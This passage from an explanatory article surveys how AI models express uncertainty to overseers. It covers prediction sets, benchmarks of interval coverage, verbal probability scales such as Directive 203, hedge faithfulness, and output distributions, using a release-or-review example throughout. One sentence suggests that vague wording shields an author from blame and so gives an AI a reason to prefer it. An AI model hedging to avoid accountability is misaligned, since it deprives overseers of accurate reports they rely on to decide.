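For the set "no problem, slow page", releasing gets 5 + 0.2 × (100 − 5) = 24, so the overseer orders a review. The rule of Kiyani and colleagues leaves out the outage because it lies outside the set. In tests that included medical diagnosis, Wang and Dobriban's method led to fewer critical mistakes than that rule. But their theory assumes that coverage holds in each case, while the sets in practice have only average coverage.

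The rule can't recover the probabilities that the set left out. In the release example, an overseer who sees a 90% set containing only "no break" knows only that the chance of a break is at most 10%. The worst expected loss from releasing is then 0.1 × 100 = 10, the same as for a review. With the point probability of 8%, the expected loss from releasing is 8, so releasing is better.

Two other papers extend these rules. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) applies Wang and Dobriban's rule to a series of decisions and adjusts the sets as outcomes arrive. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) covers cases where the action affects the outcome, so the overseer needs a separate set for each action.

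### How good are models' own intervals?

Most overseers will simply ask a model for an interval. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well this works on 1,000 forecasting questions drawn from news articles, such as how large the silver supply deficit would be in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main test, models could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% interval.

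None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, then Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance would explain a shortfall of only 2 or 3 points. Models did worse when the prompt didn't specify a confidence level, with GPT-5.4's coverage falling to 68%, so an overseer should always specify one.

Coverage was much lower for large quantities. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, most models were below 65% and several were below 50%. Part of this decline may come from grouping the questions by their true answers, because unexpectedly high results end up in the high groups and even a calibrated forecaster misses those more often. That effect is probably too small to explain the whole drop, since the rough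 scale of a quantity is often known in advance.

An interval is more useful if its width shows how far off the estimate might be. Qin and Andriushchenko found that every model gave wider intervals where its errors were larger, though the strength of the link varied. They divided both width and error by the true value, so a small true value makes both look large, which could explain some of the link. Wide intervals also don't guarantee coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were relatively wide but contained only 68% of the true values.

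*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) found far worse results on 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Across 11 models, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 about 10%. The wording of the prompts may partly explain this. One of the sample prompts asks for a "95% confidence interval", which can also mean the sampling error of a survey. A model that understood it that way would give a very narrow range for a large survey, even if it was unsure of the figure itself.

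The two studies differ on whether more reasoning improves coverage. In QuantSightBench, raising Claude Opus 4.5 from low to high reasoning effort increased its coverage from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1's coverage did not improve. Hobor and colleagues found that more effort widened intervals but had no significant effect on coverage overall.

All these models are older than GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which did well in Potash's consistency checks. Newer models generally had better coverage than their predecessors in QuantSightBench, so the latest ones may have narrowed the gap, but consistent probabilities don't imply wide enough intervals.

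### Why are the intervals too narrow?

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *LLMs are Overconfident*. Their benchmark, FermiEval, has 500 estimation questions for fitting corrections and 500 for testing, all from the Science Olympiad, a US school competition. The answers are powers of ten, such as the roughly 10¹³ pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The main models were small and are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time.

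Asking for higher confidence barely improved coverage. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the correct answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% intervals, 59% when asked for 95% and 64% when asked for 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a broad distribution over possible answers but uses only a slice of it each time. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 99% interval for the slice covers 0.99 × 65%, or about 64%, of the whole distribution, and a 90% interval covers about 59%.

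If this is right, an overseer could recover the full interval by asking many times, because the slice would fall in a different place each time. For a 90% interval, the overseer would take the 5th percentile of all the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of all the upper bounds. Token probabilities give the idea some support. Intervals built from GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for each possible answer covered 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels, so the model had information about its uncertainty that its stated intervals left out. But the tunnel is a hypothesis about behaviour. A model whose whole distribution is in the wrong place would also miss often, and asking it again wouldn't help.

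Conformal prediction can correct the intervals without a theory of why they are wrong. Epstein and colleagues measured how far each known answer fell outside its interval, took a high percentile of those distances, and extended both ends of each interval by that amount. If the amount is 2 minutes, "2 to 9 minutes" becomes "0 to 11 minutes". This brought coverage close to the stated levels. Hobor and colleagues widened intervals in proportion to their original width, and coverage also came close to 95% for most combinations of model and dataset. Both methods correct coverage on average, but they can't identify the individual questions on which a model is overconfident.

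Training may also improve intervals. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026), rewarding a model for the whole spread of its sampled predictions cut the average coverage error of 90% intervals to 0.03, compared with 0.15 after ordinary fine-tuning. Those intervals were computed from the spread of many samples, with a further statistical correction, so the result doesn't show that the model could state a good interval in a single answer.

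### What does a range of probabilities mean?

A probability range can come from different kinds of ignorance. In the release example, "0% to 40%" means that the chance of a break will be either 0% or 40% once someone looks up the library version. A range can also reflect a shortage of data. Simeone gives a formula for how far an observed frequency might be from the true probability, at a chosen confidence level. For two possible outcomes and 95% confidence, the margin is √(4.38 / 2n), where n is the number of past cases. An agent that has seen 2 breaks in 25 similar changes would report 8% plus or minus 30 points, or "0% to 38%".

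These two ranges are almost the same, but they call for different responses. A single test would resolve the first, whereas the second would shrink only slowly as more changes went through. With 20 breaks in 250 changes, the second range would still be "0% to 17%". Under this conservative formula, its upper end would not fall below the overseer's 10% cut-off until the agent had seen about 5,500 changes.

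A range is enough for the decision if it lies entirely on one side of the cut-off. An overseer who sees "2% to 6%" can release the change, and one who sees "15% to 30%" should review it. If the range includes the cut-off, as "0% to 40%" does, a cautious overseer assumes the worst probability in the range. Releasing the change would then have an expected loss of 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the overseer orders a review and loses 10. Running tests in random order looks worse than ordering a review immediately, because finding the right test adds an average loss of 7 and the worst result still leads to a review, for a total of 17. With the single number, 8%, the overseer would have released the change, for an expected loss of 8.

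This result is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, even though the range seems to contain more information than the number. The theorem applies only if one report is a coarser version of the other, and here neither report can be worked out from the other. The overseer can't get the range from "8%", because the agent whose change fails 8% of the time on any server would give the same number. The range doesn't determine the 8% either, since it would be "0% to 40%" whether the new library version was 5% or 75% likely. The overall chance of a break would be 2% in the first case and 30% in the second, so the overseer should release the first change and review the second.

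Some of the extra loss comes from the cautious rule of looking only at the upper end of the range. An ideal reader would check how often changes with this range had broken the service before, and would release the change if the answer was 8%. If the report were "8%, within a range of 0% to 40%", an ideal reader could never do worse with it than with "8%" alone, because it includes that number and adds information. A cautious overseer would still order the review because the upper end is 40%.

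## What is lost when uncertainty is put into words?

People usually express uncertainty in words, and language models often do too unless asked for a number. A hedge such as "unlikely" doesn't specify a number or a range, so readers have to supply their own, and their interpretations differ.

Intelligence analysts faced this problem long before AI systems existed. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed fixed meanings for a few terms. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7%, give or take about 5.

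Kent's colleagues did not adopt his scale, but later organisations wrote their own. Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis in US intelligence agencies, has seven levels with two interchangeable terms for each.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
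| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

In the release example, the 8% chance of a break is "very unlikely" on this scale. That term covers 5% to 20%, which includes the overseer's 10% cut-off between release and review, so an overseer who takes it to mean about 7% will release the change, and one who takes it to mean about 15% will order a review. If the agent said only "unlikely", which means at least 20% under the directive, the overseer should order a review.

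Other scales define the same words differently. On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale, "very unlikely" means less than 10%, so an overseer using that scale would release the change. The British government's scale has gaps between its terms, and 8% falls between "remote chance" (up to about 5%) and "highly unlikely" (about 10% to 20%). A fixed scale therefore helps only if both the AI and the overseer use it.

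### How much do seven terms leave out?

A choice among seven terms can carry at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits of information, and reaches that maximum only if the AI uses all seven equally often. A whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 could carry up to 6.7 bits. In practice the difference is much smaller, because models use few of the available percentages. In Dai and Wang's tests, the percentages were so concentrated on a few values that they carried at most about 3 bits.

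The number of bits also matters less than where the boundaries between the terms lie. Suppose half of an agent's changes have a 6% chance of breaking the service and the other half have an 18% chance. An overseer who is given these numbers releases the safer half and reviews the rest, for an average loss of (6 + 10) / 2 = 8. Under Directive 203, both halves are "very unlikely" to break the service. Even an overseer with perfect records, who knows that 12% of such changes fail, can do no better than to review them all, for a loss of 10. A two-term scale divided at 10% would have avoided the extra loss of 2.

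### What can words add?

"There is a chance that the change will break the service" and "It is doubtful that the change will break the service" could both describe a risk of 8%. But "a chance" draws attention to reasons the service might break, and "doubtful" to reasons it might not. Psychologists call this directionality, which a bare number lacks.

The directionality of a phrase can carry information. If an agent writes "a chance" only when it has noticed a warning sign, such as an unfamiliar library, the overseer can learn from the phrase that there was a warning sign, which "8%" leaves out. Nobody could work out the phrase from the number alone, so in Blackwell's terms it is not a coarser version of the number. But the overseer still doesn't learn what the warning sign was, and may respond to the phrase's tone even when the agent chose it for no particular reason.

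An agent can also use words to avoid being more precise than its evidence allows. If it has seen 2 breaks in 25 similar changes, it has little basis for distinguishing 8% from 12%. In 2007, the US National Intelligence Council told its readers that it used words such as "may be" and "suggest" when it could not assess a likelihood because the relevant information was missing or fragmentary. This helps readers who know the rule, but others could equally take "may" to mean that the analysts had a good estimate and that it was low. Vague wording can also protect its author from blame, which gives an AI another reason to prefer it.

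### Do models and people mean the same thing?

In two studies, models turned words into numbers, and the results seem to conflict on how well those numbers match human usage. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, put 17 phrases into short sentences such as "They will probably launch before us". They asked each model how probable the event was, given the statement, and compared the answers with a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 percentage points for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely", but did not differ for "almost certain" or "about even".

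*npj Complexity* published a later version in 2026. In *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an article for the researchers' institute, Ballon reports significant differences for 13 of the 17 phrases in that version. People took "likely" to mean a probability of about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it near four-fifths.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, found a closer match. They asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions conveys, repeating each question ten times. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and nearly matched the human values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave the other expressions, including both "unlikely" and "likely", somewhat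 higher probabilities than people do.

"Possible" produced the largest gap, with an average of about 51% for models and 37% for people, and the models also disagreed most with one another about it. The human average is a poor guide because few people interpret the word that way. Some take "possible" to mean barely above zero, and others about even odds. If an agent wrote that a break was "possible", the two groups would make opposite decisions about releasing the change.

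The age of the models probably explains part of the difference between the studies. Tang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Llama 2 models and ERNIE-4, all now several generations old. But newer models don't always match human usage better, since GPT-3.5 came closer to it than GPT-4 did. The designs differ too. Tang and colleagues counted statistically significant differences, which can be small, whereas Petridis and colleagues looked mainly at the shape of the whole scale.

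A model's opinion of an event also affects how it interprets an uncertainty expression in a sentence. Belem and colleagues (2024), cited by Petridis and colleagues, found that models give the same expression a higher probability when they believe the statement it is attached to. People do this too, but much less. A model that read "They will probably launch before us" may therefore have mixed the meaning of "probably" with its own view of launches. Petridis and colleagues avoided this by presenting the words alone, but overseers always encounter them in sentences.

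Both studies found that models match people best at the fixed points of the scale and assign "likely" a higher probability than people do. Petridis and colleagues infer that people will underestimate the probability behind a model's hedge. If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", meaning 25%, and the patient takes it to mean 15%, the patient is too reassured.

This inference assumes that models choose words the same way they read them, but there is evidence against that. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (*Consistent but Miscalibrated*, 2026) gave nine models probability estimates and had them pick a word for each from a list. All nine tended to pick words that were too strong compared with scales written by experts, although for GPT-5.4 the average bias was only 1 percentage point. A reader using those scales would overestimate the probability. So an overseer can't correct for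 the mismatch by always adding or always subtracting a few points.

A model may also misjudge which phrases are ambiguous, in which case it can't be relied on to avoid phrases like "possible". *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* compared GPT-4's ratings of the ambiguity of 23 phrases with those of 25 people. The slope of the line relating the two sets of ratings was 0.53 for investment decisions and 0.71 for medical ones, where identical ratings would give 1. Noise in the ratings could account for some of the difference.

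### There and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model uses probability phrases consistently. They gave the model a number between 0 and 100, asked for a word or short phrase describing that probability, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase represents. The round-trip error is the distance between the two numbers. They ran this test 150 times per model, using 26 different starting numbers.

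A model that returns only k evenly spaced numbers cannot avoid an average error of 25/k points, because each number stands for a band 100/k points wide. A model that answers 50 to every question has an average error of 25, so any model with a larger error does worse than that.

| Model | Different numbers returned | Unavoidable error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
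| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Four of the 19 models, all small, had errors above 25 points. The best models are consistent enough for a rough judgement, but an error of 5 points could turn 8% into 13% and change the decision from release to review. The error near 8% may be smaller than the average, which was taken over starting numbers from the whole scale. But the same model did both translations here, and an overseer who reads the phrase differently from the model adds further error.

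### Do hedges match the model's own confidence?

Even if everyone agreed on what "likely" means, a model might use the word when it was nearly certain or had no idea. *MetaFaith* measures this mismatch with a faithfulness score, F, which is one minus the average gap between how decisive a scoring model rates each assertion and how confident the tested model is in it.

Suppose an agent says without hedging that its change compiles (decisiveness 1, confidence 0.9) and that it will "probably" pass the tests (decisiveness 0.7, confidence 0.4). The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2, so F is 0.8.

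A model that never hedges can score too high on a simple average of F over many questions. If its confidence were 0.95 on nine questions and 0.15 on the tenth, it would score 0.87. Researchers therefore sort the responses into ten bands by confidence, average F within each band, and then average those results. If every band contains responses, a model that never hedges scores about 0.5, the same as one that hedges at random.

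By this measure, the 16 models in the *MetaFaith* tests hedged badly. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, their average scores over ten datasets ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and they often sounded completely certain even when their repeated answers disagreed. Picking the best of several simple instructions for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. The exact wording of the instruction made little difference.

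The method that gives *MetaFaith* its name worked better. One model writes instructions telling a second model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty, along with examples of hedges. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts, this raised GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. People preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple instruction in 83% of comparisons. The scores are somewhat rough, because the scoring model's ratings of decisiveness correlated with human ratings at only about 0.67.

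None of the three methods tested for making confidence match accuracy improved faithfulness, and two made it much worse. On the same questions, those two lowered GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. Scores that low can occur when nearly all the answers fall into a few confidence bands, so the real drop may be smaller. Still, an overseer can't infer from a developer's improvements to a model's calibration that its hedges have improved too.

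### Could a reader learn a model's private dictionary?

These scores compare a model's words with what people take them to mean. A model might use words differently from people but consistently, for example by saying "perhaps" only when it is 80% confident. An overseer could then learn what level of confidence each word indicates.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested this idea on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, the researchers calculated the average confidence that went with each hedge, then used this dictionary of averages to predict the model's confidence on new questions. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one. An overseer would therefore need a new dictionary for each kind of task.

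Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors, 0.08 and 0.12, mostly because its confidence hardly varied from one hedge to another, with a standard deviation of only 8% of the mean. If a model is about equally confident when it writes "perhaps" and "very likely", a dictionary predicts that confidence well, but the reader learns little from the choice of word.

Models tended to keep their hedges in the same order from one dataset to another, but often because the researchers counted "no hedge" as one of the entries. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between the orderings was 0.88 with that entry and 0.27 without it. Whether such a model hedged at all is much more informative than which hedge it used. In the four models tested with the instructions from *MetaFaith*, the confidence behind different hedges became even more alike.

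Hedges may nevertheless be a better guide to accuracy than the alternatives. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 80 models and found that uncertainty expressed in words was better calibrated than both stated percentages and token probabilities, and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This doesn't contradict the finding about private dictionaries, because it concerns accuracy rather than the model's internal confidence. Even if hedges are crude, an overseer learns more from a model that hedges only when it is struggling than from one that answers "95%" to nearly everything.

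### Training models to hedge

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* trains models to express uncertainty instead of instructing them to. The method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, has the model answer each training question ten times and measures how much each answer agrees with the others. Another model then adds a hedge to each answer from a fixed table. For example, 60% agreement gets "likely" and 85% gets "very likely". The original model is then trained on the rewritten answers. The method doesn't require knowing which answers are true, because it aims only to make the words match the model's own uncertainty.

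On PopQA, this raised the faithfulness of OLMo2 13B, a small open model, from 0.52 to 0.78 and left its answers nearly as accurate as before. Instructing the model to express uncertainty gave a score of 0.58. A different set of hedges worked equally well, so a developer could probably train a model to use the terms of Directive 203. A version that produced a number instead of a word scored 0.81, which suggests that learning to use words faithfully is not much harder than learning to use numbers.

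A report can score highly and still lead an overseer to a worse decision. The table assigns the word "impossible" to any confidence up to 10%, so an agent trained this way would call the 8% chance of a break "impossible". If the scoring model counts "impossible" as 0, the gap is 0.08 and the report scores 0.92. The overseer in the release example would make the same choice given either the word or the number. But if a review cost 3, an overseer told "impossible" would release the change, at an expected loss of 8, when a review would have been better.

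The training also produced some odd answers. About a third of OLMo2 13B's answers on PopQA carried the hedge "impossible". When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley had directed it. This is faithful, but "I don't know" would be more useful to a reader who wants to know the director. The method also doesn't correct false beliefs, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times learns to call that answer "certain".

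### One word for the risk, another for how firm it is

A single hedge can't show both how likely an event is and how much evidence supports the estimate. Directive 203 separates the two and tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. An AI could also use two scales. An agent that has seen 2 breaks in 25 changes and one that has seen 20 in 250 would then both say "very unlikely", but the second could add that it had higher confidence in its estimate.

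Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested how well models put likelihood and certainty into words. They created 100 artificial predictions that varied in likelihood and in the amount of supporting evidence, which was equivalent to between 50 and 950 past cases. For each prediction, a model saw 100 numbers drawn from it and chose one of seven words for its likelihood and one of seven for its certainty. The score, from 0 to 1, fell when a model used a stronger word for a smaller quantity or left some of the words unused.

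GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. Its word choices moved steadily up the scale as the probability rose, whereas GPT-4, in a similar test by Tang and colleagues, often kept the same word when the numbers changed. For certainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and no model exceeded 0.40. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" regardless of the evidence. Giving them the likelihood and the amount of evidence directly did not help, so they had trouble choosing the words, not doing the arithmetic.

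The low scores for certainty may be partly unfair. With evidence equivalent to 50 cases, the standard deviation of a prediction is at most about 7 percentage points, so none of the predictions was very uncertain. A sensible speaker might never call one of them "completely uncertain", and would score lower as a result. When the researchers scored the models by the spread of each prediction instead, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57. That is still far below its score for likelihood, so an overseer has more reason to trust the model when it says "very unlikely" than when it says "somewhat certain".

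### Making the claim vaguer

A speaker who is unsure of the details can also be less specific. Instead of "The outage probably began at 14:05", an agent can write "The outage began between 14:00 and 14:30", perhaps without needing a hedge. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) treat a vague claim as a set of answers, so that "in the early 1960s" stands for all the years it covers. Conformal prediction can then use past questions with known answers to determine how vague the model's claims must be if an overseer wants 90% of them to be true.

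Leaving out details the agent is unsure of avoids the question of what "probably" means, because the reader only has to understand the claim itself. But this approach has the same weaknesses as the prediction sets it is built on. The reader may also not notice that the agent was unsure, since people often leave out details because they don't matter.

The method, like prediction sets, helps little in the release example, because the only claim vaguer than "The change will not break the service" is that the change either will or won't break it.

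### Hedges that hide their reasons

Like "8%", the hedge "very unlikely" fits both an agent that is missing a fact and one that faces pure chance.

Legal questions add another reason to hedge. Under the EU AI Act, software that screens job applicants generally counts as high-risk. There is an exception for software that performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. An AI tool that checks compliance with the Act might write "This system may be high-risk" because the company hasn't said whether its software profiles applicants, which one question would settle. The tool might also write it because the law makes the answer conditional, in which case a correct answer has to keep the qualification.

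A study of compliance checkers for the Act found that their hedges did not distinguish missing facts from qualifications the law requires. A company that reads "may be high-risk" can't tell whether to send the tool more information or plan around a condition that more information won't remove.

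## Does asking for a full distribution solve the problem?

An overseer who asks about an amount can request an outcome distribution, which gives a probability for every possible value. Anyone can work out the mean and the 90% interval from it, so an ideal reader loses nothing by getting the distribution instead of those summaries. It also shows how likely extreme values are and whether the probability is concentrated around one value or several.

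Suppose an agent predicts how many minutes of downtime two changes will cause.

| Downtime | 1 min | 2 min | 6 min | 10 min | 11 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change with one peak | 5% | 5% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Change with two peaks | 5% | 45% | 0% | 45% | 5% |

Both changes have a mean of 6 minutes and a 90% interval of 2 to 10 minutes. Suppose customers lose unsaved work if an outage lasts more than 8 minutes, a loss of 100, and a standby server would prevent this at a cost of 20. Without the standby, the expected loss is 10 for the change whose distribution has one peak and 50 for the change whose distribution has two. The overseer should pay for the standby only in the two-peak case, but can't tell which case it is from the mean and the interval.

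Two peaks often mean that the outcome depends on a fact the AI doesn't know. For example, an outage might last 10 minutes instead of 2 if the database needs to rebuild an index. An overseer can see from the distribution that something separates the short outages from the long ones, but not what it is.

An AI can't list every possible value of a continuous quantity, so in practice it gives a few percentiles or a named curve with its parameters. Both lose some of the distribution's shape. A normal distribution (the bell curve) has only one peak, so it can't describe the second change. Percentiles can reveal a gap between peaks, but a list that stops at the 90th percentile doesn't show how bad the worst 10% of outcomes could be.

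### A yes-or-no question

For a yes-or-no event, a distribution over outcomes contains no more information than the point probability. Any further information has to be second-order, meaning that it describes uncertainty about the probability itself. In the release example, that means an 80% chance that the change cannot break the service and a 20% chance that the change has a 40% probability of breaking it.

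In papers written in the 1980s and posted online in 2013, the philosopher Henry Kyburg and the computer scientist Judea Pearl questioned whether second-order probabilities add anything to ordinary ones. In *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013), Kyburg requires the ordinary probability to equal the average of the second-order distribution, which is 8% in the release example. An overseer choosing between release and review therefore needs only the 8%.

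The second-order distribution is useful when the overseer can investigate. The overseer can use it to calculate that finding out which of the two probabilities is right would lower the expected loss from 8 to 2, so the answer is worth up to 6. If an agent's 8% came from pure chance, the agent would put all its second-order probability on 8%, and the overseer would know that investigating wouldn't lower the expected loss.

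But the overseer still doesn't know which test would settle the question. Trying six tests in random order leads to an average loss of 9, so the overseer releases the change and loses 8, as with the point probability. The second-order report would help if there were only four tests, because the average loss from a random search would then be 7. It would also help if an engineer could find the answer at a loss of 5, which would again bring the total loss to 7.

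The meaning of "right probability" is also a problem. The 40% is the chance of a break given that the server runs the new library version. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) explains that higher-order probabilities are conditional expectations that come entirely from the original model. Pearl similarly argues in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) that information about a probability's accuracy is already part of the model that produced the probability. A second-order distribution is therefore a conditional report that omits the name of the open question, so it is coarser in Blackwell's sense than a report that includes it.

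A second-order distribution is ambiguous if it doesn't name the unknown facts its probabilities depend on. Suppose the agent counted the exact timing of future requests as an unknown fact, along with the library version. Given both, the change would either certainly break the service or certainly not. The agent would then put 92% on a breakage probability of 0% and 8% on a probability of 100%. This also averages to 8%, but it makes an investigation look worth 7.2, even though nobody can learn the timing in advance. An overseer who asks for a second-order distribution therefore has to specify which facts to include.

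*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for even less, only a probability and the model's confidence in that probability on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent might answer "8%, with confidence 0.6", but the scale defines only 0 and 1, so the overseer can't use the 0.6 to calculate the value of investigating. As with other second-order reports, no scoring rule based on actual outcomes can reliably reward the agent for reporting its confidence honestly.

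### How good are the distributions that models state?

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked six models for distributions over 178 statistics about salaries, company finance and health, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models had probably never seen the exact figures but could estimate them by reasoning. Each model chose a type of distribution and gave its parameters, and the researchers compared its estimate with one based on five random data points, such as five patients.

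Most models were about as accurate on average as the five data points, and some were much worse. OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than the five points on 37% of the salary questions, 51% of the finance questions and 74% of the health questions. Against 30 data points, those shares were 9%, 51% and 38%. Updating o4-mini's distribution with the sampled points usually gave a better estimate than the points alone.

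The spread of a distribution should show the overseer how far off the estimate might be. For health statistics, models tended to give wider distributions where their errors were larger, but they did not do so reliably for salaries or finance. Every model also systematically overestimated, with more than a quarter of the true values falling in the lowest quarter of its distributions. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

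The format itself can cause errors. One of the available curves, the lognormal, takes its parameters on a logarithmic scale. A model that enters 30 for a median of $30 has instead specified a median of about $10 trillion, and the prompt had to include a warning about this mistake.

The tails need particular caution because they are much of what a distribution adds to an interval. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, of quantities whose growth accelerates and may then reverse. In 50 simulated epidemics, the models saw 60 steps of exponential growth and had to forecast up to 210 steps ahead, past a public-health intervention that brought cases down. More capable models gave worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and forecast quality. When the growth before the fall was linear,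 the correlation was +0.61. In the other datasets where the researchers scored each percentile separately, most of the harm to forecast quality came from the 90th percentile, which the capable models set high enough to match continued growth, but the growth stopped.

Every simulated epidemic ended in an intervention, so a forecaster who reasonably gave continued growth a 15% chance would also have scored badly. US measles data are better evidence, because Merrill and colleagues used every season with adequate records from 1928 to 1962. In those data, the correlation fell from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks. Telling the models in one sentence that the numbers described a communicable disease removed most of the effect at 20 weeks.

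An overseer who asks only yes-or-no questions might never notice this failure. In forecasts about a simulated strategy game, the more capable models did worse on full distributions at long range but better on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a treasury would exceed its earlier level.

### Can a model describe its own range of answers?

A model may give different answers when asked the same question many times. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can describe that variation in a single reply, such as "I'm 75% sure that it's Paris, but it could also be Toulouse or Marseille".

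They define an ideal summary as one that carries the same information about further answers as a sample of answers does:

I(A; B) = I(S; B)

Here A is the sample, S is the summary and B is another answer from the same model. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary falls short if it omits a possibility, adds one the model would not give, or gets the possibilities' relative likelihoods wrong.

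To measure this, the researchers take 50 answers as the sample, then draw more from the model. They hide one word in one of these new answers, and a judge model predicts it twice, once from the summary and once from the sample. In one illustration, the answer is "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901". The judge gives "Barton" a probability of 70% from the summary and 78% from the sample, so the summary is close but not ideal. The SelfReflect score is the average distance between the two predictions over many words and questions, so lower is better. When the researchers paired a good summary with one that left out some possibilities or details, the good one scored better 93% of the time.

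The scores are hard to interpret on their own, so Kirchhof and colleagues compared each summary's score with that of the model's ordinary answer, which mentions no alternatives. The table shows four of the 20 models, with scores multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 104 | 88 |
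| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 96 |
| Qwen3 8B | 103 | 104 | 89 |

Asking for a summary directly never improved the score by more than 2 points and usually made it worse. The models listed several possibilities, but often not the answers they would have given. Qwen2.5 72B's summaries offered more than one answer for 85% of the questions where its sampled answers differed, but also for 67% of those where they agreed. Fine-tuning on 10,000 good summaries helped on the training questions but not on new ones.

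Sampling first worked much better. When the researchers drew 20 answers and gave them back to the model to summarise, the score improved for 19 of the 20 models, by 4 to 14 points. Qwen2.5 72B's summaries were about as good as those people wrote from the same kind of sample. An overseer can therefore get a fair description of a model's answers by querying it repeatedly. For most of the models, this took about three times as long as a single answer. All 20 were open models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may depend less on sampling first.

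A low score doesn't guarantee a useful report. The researchers expect that pasting 50 answers together would get a very low score, but few overseers would want to read the result.

Researchers can also ask for a probability for each candidate answer. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), this improved calibration on several datasets but worsened it for the small model Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to do this by rewarding it for listing three different answers, as many of them right as possible, with accurate probabilities. On medical cases, its lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 in three separate replies from a model trained to give one answer. But its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so an overseer who wants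 only the most likely diagnosis would be worse off with the list.

### Reading a distribution from inside the model

Repeated queries may be unnecessary if a model's internal state already contains the distribution. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested this in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* by giving Llama-2-7B, an older open model, many series of numbers to continue. For each series, they sampled 100 continuations and recorded the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally) just before it began to write. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to use the hidden states to predict percentiles of the 100 samples.

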